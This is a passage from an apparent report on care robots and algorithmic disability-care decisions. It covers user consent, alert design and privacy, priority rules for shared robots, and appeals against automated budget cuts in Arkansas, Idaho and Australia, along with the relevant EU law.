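| "Help me wash every day" | She pushes the arm away | Stops and backs off | Whether a warmer room, another hour or a human helper would suit her |
| "No cameras in my home" | She smiles at the robot's camera | Keeps the camera off | Whether she knows that it records |
| "I don't eat meat" | She asks for the ham on the table | Tells her it is ham, and serves it if she still wants it | Whether she has changed or is confused about the food |
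| "Call my daughter if I get lost" | She says "Don't call" while lost at night | Calls, and tells her so | Whether she still wants this arrangement |

The last row differs because Joan wrote the instruction for exactly this situation, a call is a small intrusion, and the danger is immediate. An instruction to call whenever she "seemed upset" would be too vague to override her. The decision about the ham is more debatable. Her family may feel that the robot has betrayed her, but I think withholding food from a hungry woman because of a four-year-old form would be worse.

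### Alerts, reports and memory

If María did accept fall alerts, she would still have to choose what triggers one, who receives it, what it contains and how long she has to cancel it. Suppose the robot correctly detects two falls a year but also wrongly detects one every week, such as when she sits down heavily. Matthew would get 54 alerts a year, 4% of them real, and he would soon stop hurrying to the phone. If the robot first asked María whether she was all right, and she cancelled 50 of the 52 false alarms within a minute, he would get four alerts a year, two of them real, and she would not have to explain the other 50 to him.

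If María doesn't answer, the system should send the alert, because a fall may have left her unable to respond. A stroke can leave someone unaware that anything is wrong, so she should decide beforehand whether signs such as slurred speech trigger a call even if she says she is fine. An alert about a refused tablet needs separate permission, because agreeing to fall alerts doesn't cover it.

An alert also needs far less detail than the machine holds. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled American adults about what they tell AI assistants. The participants usually described a need and left out the diagnosis. One asked for wheelchair-accessible outings without naming the condition. An alert can do the same. A neighbour who reads "María needs help getting up" knows what to do without being told about her stroke or how long she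 had been in the bathroom.

Six of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell other people, largely because they thought of the assistant as a helper that didn't judge them. Three thought mainly of the company storing the conversation and told the assistant less. With a care robot, a relative or provider often has access to the account as well. One blind participant, who used a sibling's paid account, was happy for the assistant to remember everything "as long as I'm the only one who can access it". María might tell a robot at midnight that she feels dizzy, but say nothing if she knew that Matthew would read it at breakfast.

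An assistant's memory saves effort, and seven of the 12 people welcomed it. But the assistant can also apply what it remembers in the wrong situation or to the wrong person. One person with muscular dystrophy had mentioned that caregivers set things out in the morning. After that, whenever the assistant suggested an evening glass of water, it added a reminder to have caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. Another person researched something for a client, and the assistant treated the client's details as the user's own. In a shared home, a mistake like that could put a husband's diagnosis in his wife's care record.

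Four of the eight people who discussed having a "remember this?" button on every message didn't want it. One explained that nobody can predict when a fact will be relevant. Participants were more interested in controlling which conversations the assistant could use a fact in, who could see it and how long it was kept, and one wanted the assistant to explain why it was bringing something up. If designers simply weakened the assistant's memory, people who type slowly or are tired of explaining would have to start again each time.

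The study's participants were mostly experienced technology users, and few if any had intellectual disabilities. None described a relative reading a care robot's reports, but the controls suit such reports well. María could let Matthew see fall alerts for three months, keep her conversations private, and have the robot tell her each time it sends something.

### One robot, several people

When several people share a robot, following one person's instruction can leave another waiting. *Designing for Disagreement* (Ng, 2026) proposes that the organisation approve a short menu of priority rules, such as most urgent first or first come, first served, and that authorised staff choose one for a given period. The robot would tell anyone it puts off which rule it is following, and that person could contest that delay without reopening the rule for everybody.

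In Ng's example, a tourist asks a guide robot in a busy station for directions just as a distressed person reports a lost wallet. The robot helps the distressed person first, tells the tourist that urgent needs come first, and says it will return. If the tourist objects, the robot explains briefly and can call a member of staff. The tourist can't change the rule, but the robot logs the objection for later review.

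Refusing an instant override makes sense here because an override by one person would take the robot away from someone else. Each user must still be able to stop the robot from touching her. In a shared home, the residents should also approve the menu themselves. If the staff choose it alone, the robot's schedule will probably follow the staff rota.

Each rule disadvantages somebody. Suppose Leila wants 20 minutes of help sorting her clothes and Tom wants a tissue, which takes one minute. If the robot serves Leila first, Tom waits 20 minutes, but if it serves Tom first, she waits one. Doing short jobs first reduces the total wait here, but if small requests keep arriving, Leila could wait all afternoon unless there is a limit on how long anyone can be put off. First come, first served favours people who speak quickly. A man who needs 40 seconds to spell a request with his eyes will keep losing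 his place unless the robot orders requests by when each person starts to signal.

Explaining a delay can also reveal private information. "I'm helping Leila in the toilet" reveals where she is to everyone in the lounge, and "most vulnerable first" reveals how the house has classified her. "I'm with someone else and will be about ten minutes" is enough for Tom to decide whether to wait or ask a person.

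Ng reports no test of the proposal and acknowledges that some people may find it harder than others to contest a delay. The house should therefore record how long each resident waits as well as how often each one objects. If it counted only objections, a resident who can't use the contest button could wait the longest and still appear satisfied.

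## Complaints, human review and legal appeal

If the support team considers Ruth's request for hotter tea and rejects it, her next objection has to go to people who may take weeks to answer. That objection may concern something more important, such as how many hours of help a public programme pays for. Ruth is alone from 9:00 to 16:00 because of that decision. In some places the decision is made using a formula, and if the formula gives her fewer hours, she will depend on the robot arm for more of the day.

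The best-documented disputes about automated decisions in daily care are over such hours and budgets. These disputes are useful to anyone designing a way to appeal a device's decisions, because judges have examined in detail how the appeals failed.

### What has to exist beyond the device

To appeal, Ruth needs a record of what she asked for, what answer she got and which rule produced it, in a form she can read. A reviewer with the power to change the outcome has to decide by a deadline, and her support has to continue until then. She also needs an advocate who knows the system and takes her side, because an appeal takes documents, phone calls and stamina.

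A maker can offer all of this for a device. For instance, if an update lowers the arm's temperature limit, the maker can keep the old limit while Ruth appeals, unless that endangers other people. If she wants something the arm has never done, there is no earlier support to continue, so somebody has to arrange a stopgap, such as an insulated cup that her assistant fills before leaving.

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions that companies, universities, public bodies and individuals sent to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics principles. Most submitters imagined an appeal much like one against a human decision. The submissions raised four questions that any appeal process has to settle: what people can contest, who can contest it, who is accountable, and what kind of review they get.

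Many submitters wanted people to be able to contest a system's design, data and decision rules as well as its individual results. Ruth could then challenge the 50°C limit itself, not just ask for one hot drink. Some also wanted groups to be able to bring cases together and others to be able to act on an affected person's behalf. Both suit daily care, where an error in a formula can affect everyone with the same condition. A relative should still need the user's permission, because otherwise Matthew could appeal against María's refusal of the robot.

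According to one submission, accountability should rest with those who have "the power to do something about the problem". A robot arm's maker, its funder and the therapist who set it up can each send Ruth to the other two, so the contract should name one of them to receive every appeal and make sure it is answered. The organisation that made the decision can usually reverse it fastest, while an outside reviewer is slower but more independent. Ruth needs both kinds of review, with a short deadline for the internal one.

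Most of the submissions came from academics and the private sector, so they included little from the people most likely to need an appeal. Several warned against relying on appeals alone, because appeals leave the work to the injured person. None described in detail how someone would ask for a review.

### Arkansas replaces its nurses' judgement

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid should get. Then the state began feeding the answers to a long questionnaire into a formula that put each person in a group with a set number of hours. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. The disabled people who sued said the change had cut their hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's summary of one of the cases, *Arkansas Department of Human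 Services v. Ledgerwood*.

People learned about the formula when their care hours fell, and it took lawsuits to find its errors. Lecher reported that the software ignored diabetes problems and miscoded cerebral palsy, and that the coding error affected hundreds of people. Dobbs could have disputed every answer on her questionnaire without finding either error. An appeal process therefore has to let someone with the right expertise inspect the formula.

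The courts could stop the state from using the formula, but they did not determine how many hours of care anyone needed. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the hours of Bradley Ledgerwood and the others who had sued. It also ruled that they didn't have to go through the agency's own appeals first. In May 2018 a judge barred the formula because the state had not given the public adequate notice of it, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The state issued an emergency rule that week to keep using the formula, and the judge suspended the rule and held the agency in contempt. The state Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding in 2019 by five votes to two, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Because the 2018 ban was based on inadequate notice, the state might have been able to keep the same faulty formula if it had announced it properly.

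Arkansas could not simply go back to having nurses decide care hours. The federal Medicaid agency told the state that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The agency's concern has some merit, because two nurses may give the same person different hours. But a formula that miscodes cerebral palsy makes the same mistake for everyone who has it. It would be better to use the formula's figure as a starting point and let a nurse depart from it with written reasons.

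The legislature later told the state to drop the formula, according to an account from the plaintiffs' side that Common Dreams (2025) published. Another lawsuit concerned cuts after assessments with a computerised tool. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023) reports that three people had appealed immediately and asked to keep their support, as the US Constitution entitled them to do. The state cut it anyway, and they spent several months without help getting out of bed, washing, cooking or using the toilet.

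Under the settlement, which a judge approved in July 2023, support continues automatically for anyone who appeals in time, unless they opt out. People have 35 days to appeal instead of 30, and the state must tell Legal Aid how many appeals it receives. The 2016 formula is no longer used, and a person facing a cut in late 2026 should ask an adviser about the settlement's terms.

### Idaho's budget tool

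In 2011 Idaho notified adults with developmental disabilities that it was cutting their Medicaid budgets. Some budgets fell by more than half, according to Courthouse News. The ACLU of Idaho says the state called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets" and refused to disclose its formula until a court injunction required it to.

*K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, a 2016 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, describes how the tool worked. An assessor visited, ticked boxes about the person's needs and entered the answers in a computer. The software started from a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation and then made further adjustments. She then had to plan a year's services within the total.

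The state started with 3,512 people's records to build the tool, but so many had errors or gaps that the software used only 733. The state's own staff estimated that the tool gave up to 15% of people too little, but nobody had checked the true figure. A person at the department used to reconsider disputed budgets, and raised 62% of them. People with the worst budgets were probably the most likely to ask, so that rate can't be applied to all budgets. The state abolished the reconsideration process even though the rate of increases was a strong reason to keep it.

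The remaining appeal was weak. People had 28 days to appeal after the state ruled on their service plan, and a hearing officer could confirm the ruling or send it back, but could not change a budget. A programme manager could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which nobody had defined, and did not have to explain a refusal. People also couldn't use the assessor's scoring booklet at the hearing, because the publisher wanted to protect its copyright, so they had no good way to prove a scoring mistake.

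Judge B. Lynn Winmill was especially concerned about who would help people appeal. Gathering documents for an appeal took hours, and the hearing usually took another two to four. A service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. At least 859 people had no guardian and did not live with a close relative. When a lawyer asked the manager how the state made sure that people without help could appeal, she said she was not aware that it did anything.

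Winmill ruled that the tool and the appeal process violated the constitutional right to due process. He ordered the state to define its standard in writing, give reasons, let people use the booklet, and get a commitment from a competent helper before it confirmed a cut.

Idaho agreed to build a new tool and aimed to finish in two years. It chose an assessment that 20 states and Washington, D.C. were using, according to the ACLU of Idaho. The assessment's owner refused to let participants see the manual. After the court ruled that they must be able to see it in some cases, the owner stopped working with Idaho. In *Memorandum Decision & Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2025), Judge Winmill held the state in contempt for missing a 2022 deadline, though he called part of its defence a close call. He also accepted that nobody seemed to have foreseen the problem with the manual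 when choosing the tool. A buyer can avoid this problem by asking, before signing, whether users may read and copy everything that affects their result.

In January 2026 the state was "back to square one" and still looking for a replacement, according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* explains that, until there is one, each person's budget stays at the highest level they have had since July 2011, and Medicaid pays trained helpers to assist with appeals. This protection has lasted far longer than anyone planned, but it covers only the size of the budget. In 2026 the governor approved a $21.8 million cut in what the state pays providers of residential support, according to East Idaho News' *Idaho governor approves $22M in Medicaid disability budget cuts*. If fewer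 providers will work for the new rates, people will get less from their protected budgets.

### Australia limits what a tribunal can change

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. In December 2025, the journalist Kate Lyons (2025) reported in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* that, according to an internal staff briefing, a computer program would generate funding plans and staff would be unable to change them. The program had not yet set anyone's budget. The day after her report, officials confirmed to senators that most participants would no longer be able to appeal their total funding to an outside body (Lyons, 2025, *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts*).

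People with Disability Australia's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’* objected that the review tribunal could only send a plan back to the original decision-maker for reassessment. Idaho's hearing officers had much the same limit. If the decision-maker then runs the same program on the same answers, the participant will get the same budget.

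Parliament passed a law in August 2026 that also allows automated decisions. The government describes these as administrative tasks such as processing claims. The Human Technology Institute (2026), commenting on the bill in May, read it as covering many types of administrative decision. A later amendment requires the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start (Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). Seven days is hardly long enough to find a lawyer. From December 10, privacy law will also require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies that they use computer programs for significant decisions (Barrett, *AI in the NDIS*), but neither duty gives anyone a right to a different decision.

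The government was still consulting on the new planning rules in 2026, so it is too early to say how often a reassessment will change a budget. A separate cut, set by law rather than by an algorithm, began on October 1. It reduces budgets for social participation and for improving daily living skills, but not for help with eating, dressing, toileting or medication. The NDIS's *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* (2026) says the change "isn't a reviewable decision". Participants can ask for a reassessment if their circumstances have significantly changed, but the agency has 90 days to decide whether to do one (NDIS, 2026).

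Even a good appeal process can't restore support that the law no longer provides. *People With Disabilities Fear Service Cuts as Trump’s DOJ Questions Legal Protections* (Armour, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department issued an opinion in June 2026 that states need not provide the services that help disabled people stay at home. If courts accept that view, a person could prove that a formula had miscounted her needs and still lose her assistant.

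### What European law covers

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a general right to contest automated decisions. They have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or the law authorises it. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Lyons and colleagues note that this seems to mean a review inside the same organisation, and that nobody has specified how it should work. Many decisions about public care budgets would fall under the exception for decisions that the law authorises, where the safeguards depend on that law.

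Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it may not apply if a caseworker genuinely weighs the computer's figure. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 by ruling that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on it.

The EU AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The overseer may be a nurse or caseworker instead of the user. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. It covers decisions about public benefits and services, so it could help someone whose care hours are cut, but it provides only an explanation.

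In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules. Article 14 now applies from December 2, 2027 to systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as deciding on benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but it depends on the postponed definition of a high-risk system, so people may be unable to rely on it before December 2027. Lawmakers have already moved these dates once, so buyers should check them before relying on them.

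Product-safety rules deal with injury. The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, generally requires an emergency stop. Machines with some autonomy must also communicate their planned actions to operators in an understandable way, which would help a user object in time. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, a voluntary international standard for personal care robots, covers robots that fetch things, physically assist people or carry them. A robot could comply with both and still repeatedly pressure its user to exercise.

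| Rule | What it offers | Daily-care systems outside it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human review of some fully automated decisions | Machines that apply one fixed limit to everybody; budgets that a person really decides |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A person able to oversee and stop the system | Dispensers that run on a simple timer; most reading apps, chat assistants and reminder robots, unless their use makes them high-risk |
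| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's part in a decision | Robot arms, insulin pumps and reading apps in ordinary home use |
| Machinery Regulation | Safe design, usually with an emergency stop | Phone apps and chat assistants; medical devices, where their own rules cover the risk |
| ISO 13482 | Tests and design rules against physical hazards | Robots that are medical devices, such as some exoskeletons; insulin pumps; apps |

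The EU's medical device rules require makers of insulin pumps to investigate and report serious incidents. A dose that a pump sets automatically at three in the morning might count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, but a human review would come too late to help.

None of these rules entitles Ruth to an answer about her tea, because the 50°C limit is the same for everyone, the arm has an emergency stop, and no public authority has made a decision about her. She can appeal only if the maker offers an appeal or the buyer has written one into the contract.

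### Sixty days with and without support

Suppose the programme that pays for Ruth's assistants tells her it will cut her help by 12 hours a week. She appeals, and the reviewer takes the full 60 days and decides in her favour.

| Day | Event | Hours lost if support stops | Hours lost if support continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The letter arrives | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Ruth appeals, with an advocate's help | 0 | 0 |
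| 14 | The cut is due to start | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | The reviewer reverses the cut | 96 | 0 |
| 77 | Full help is back in place | 108 | 0 |

If Ruth's support stops during the appeal, she loses 108 hours of help even though she wins. The programme can refund money, but it can't later provide the help she needed to get to the toilet in week three. The estimate of one week to restore her hours is also optimistic, because assistants who lose shifts may find other jobs.

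If the programme continued her support and the reviewer upheld the cut on day 70, it would have paid for 96 hours that it didn't owe. Suppose 100 people bring the same appeal and 62 of them win, the proportion of budgets that went up after Idaho's reconsiderations. Stopping support would wrongly deprive the winners of 6,696 hours (62 × 108), while continuing it would give the losers 3,648 hours too many (38 × 96). If the two kinds of error are equally bad, continuing support is better whenever more than 47% of appeals succeed. If losing an hour of needed help is three times as bad as paying for an unnecessary one, the threshold drops to 23%.

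Continued support also gives the agency a reason to decide on time, because the agency would pay for the support provided during any delay. Without it, Ruth would lose about 159 hours in all if the decision came 30 days late.

A cut should not take effect until the time to appeal has run out. If Ruth had 35 days to appeal and used 34 of them, she would already have lost nearly three weeks of help from a cut on day 14. Some people will also be afraid to keep their support during an appeal, because US Medicaid rules allow a state to try to recover the cost from someone who loses the appeal. An agency can remove that fear by promising to recover money only in cases of fraud.

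### Figures that show whether the route works

Arkansas agreed to report how many people appeal in time, but a low number could mean either that the decisions are good or that the form is impossible to fill in. So a programme should publish at least four figures together. The figures below are for an invented programme that has cut 1,000 people's hours.

| Figure | Result | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
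| Appeals started | 60 | People who never understood the letter |
| Decided within 60 days | 36 of 45 decisions | How late the other nine were |
| Upheld in the person's favour | 27 of 45 decisions | Whether the person's hours actually came back |
| Given up before a decision | 15 | Why they stopped |

The programme could truthfully announce that it decides 80% of appeals on time and that 60% succeed. But the 27 successes are only 45% of the people who started an appeal, and nobody has reviewed the cuts for the 940 people who didn't. If an independent reviewer checked a random 100 of those cuts and found 20 wrong, there would be about 188 unchallenged wrong cuts, about seven times as many as the appeals had corrected.

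A very low success rate for appeals is also ambiguous, because the first decisions may be sound or the reviewers may be approving whatever the computer produced. To tell which, the programme can give some old cases to a second reviewer who doesn't know the computer's figure or the first outcome. It should also compare people who had an advocate with people who didn't. If those with an advocate win far more often, the programme is probably turning down valid appeals from those without one, though advocates may also choose the stronger cases.

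Somebody should also phone the 15 people who gave up. One may have settled the matter informally, another may have found the paperwork too much, and another may have gone into a nursing home because she couldn't manage without the hours.
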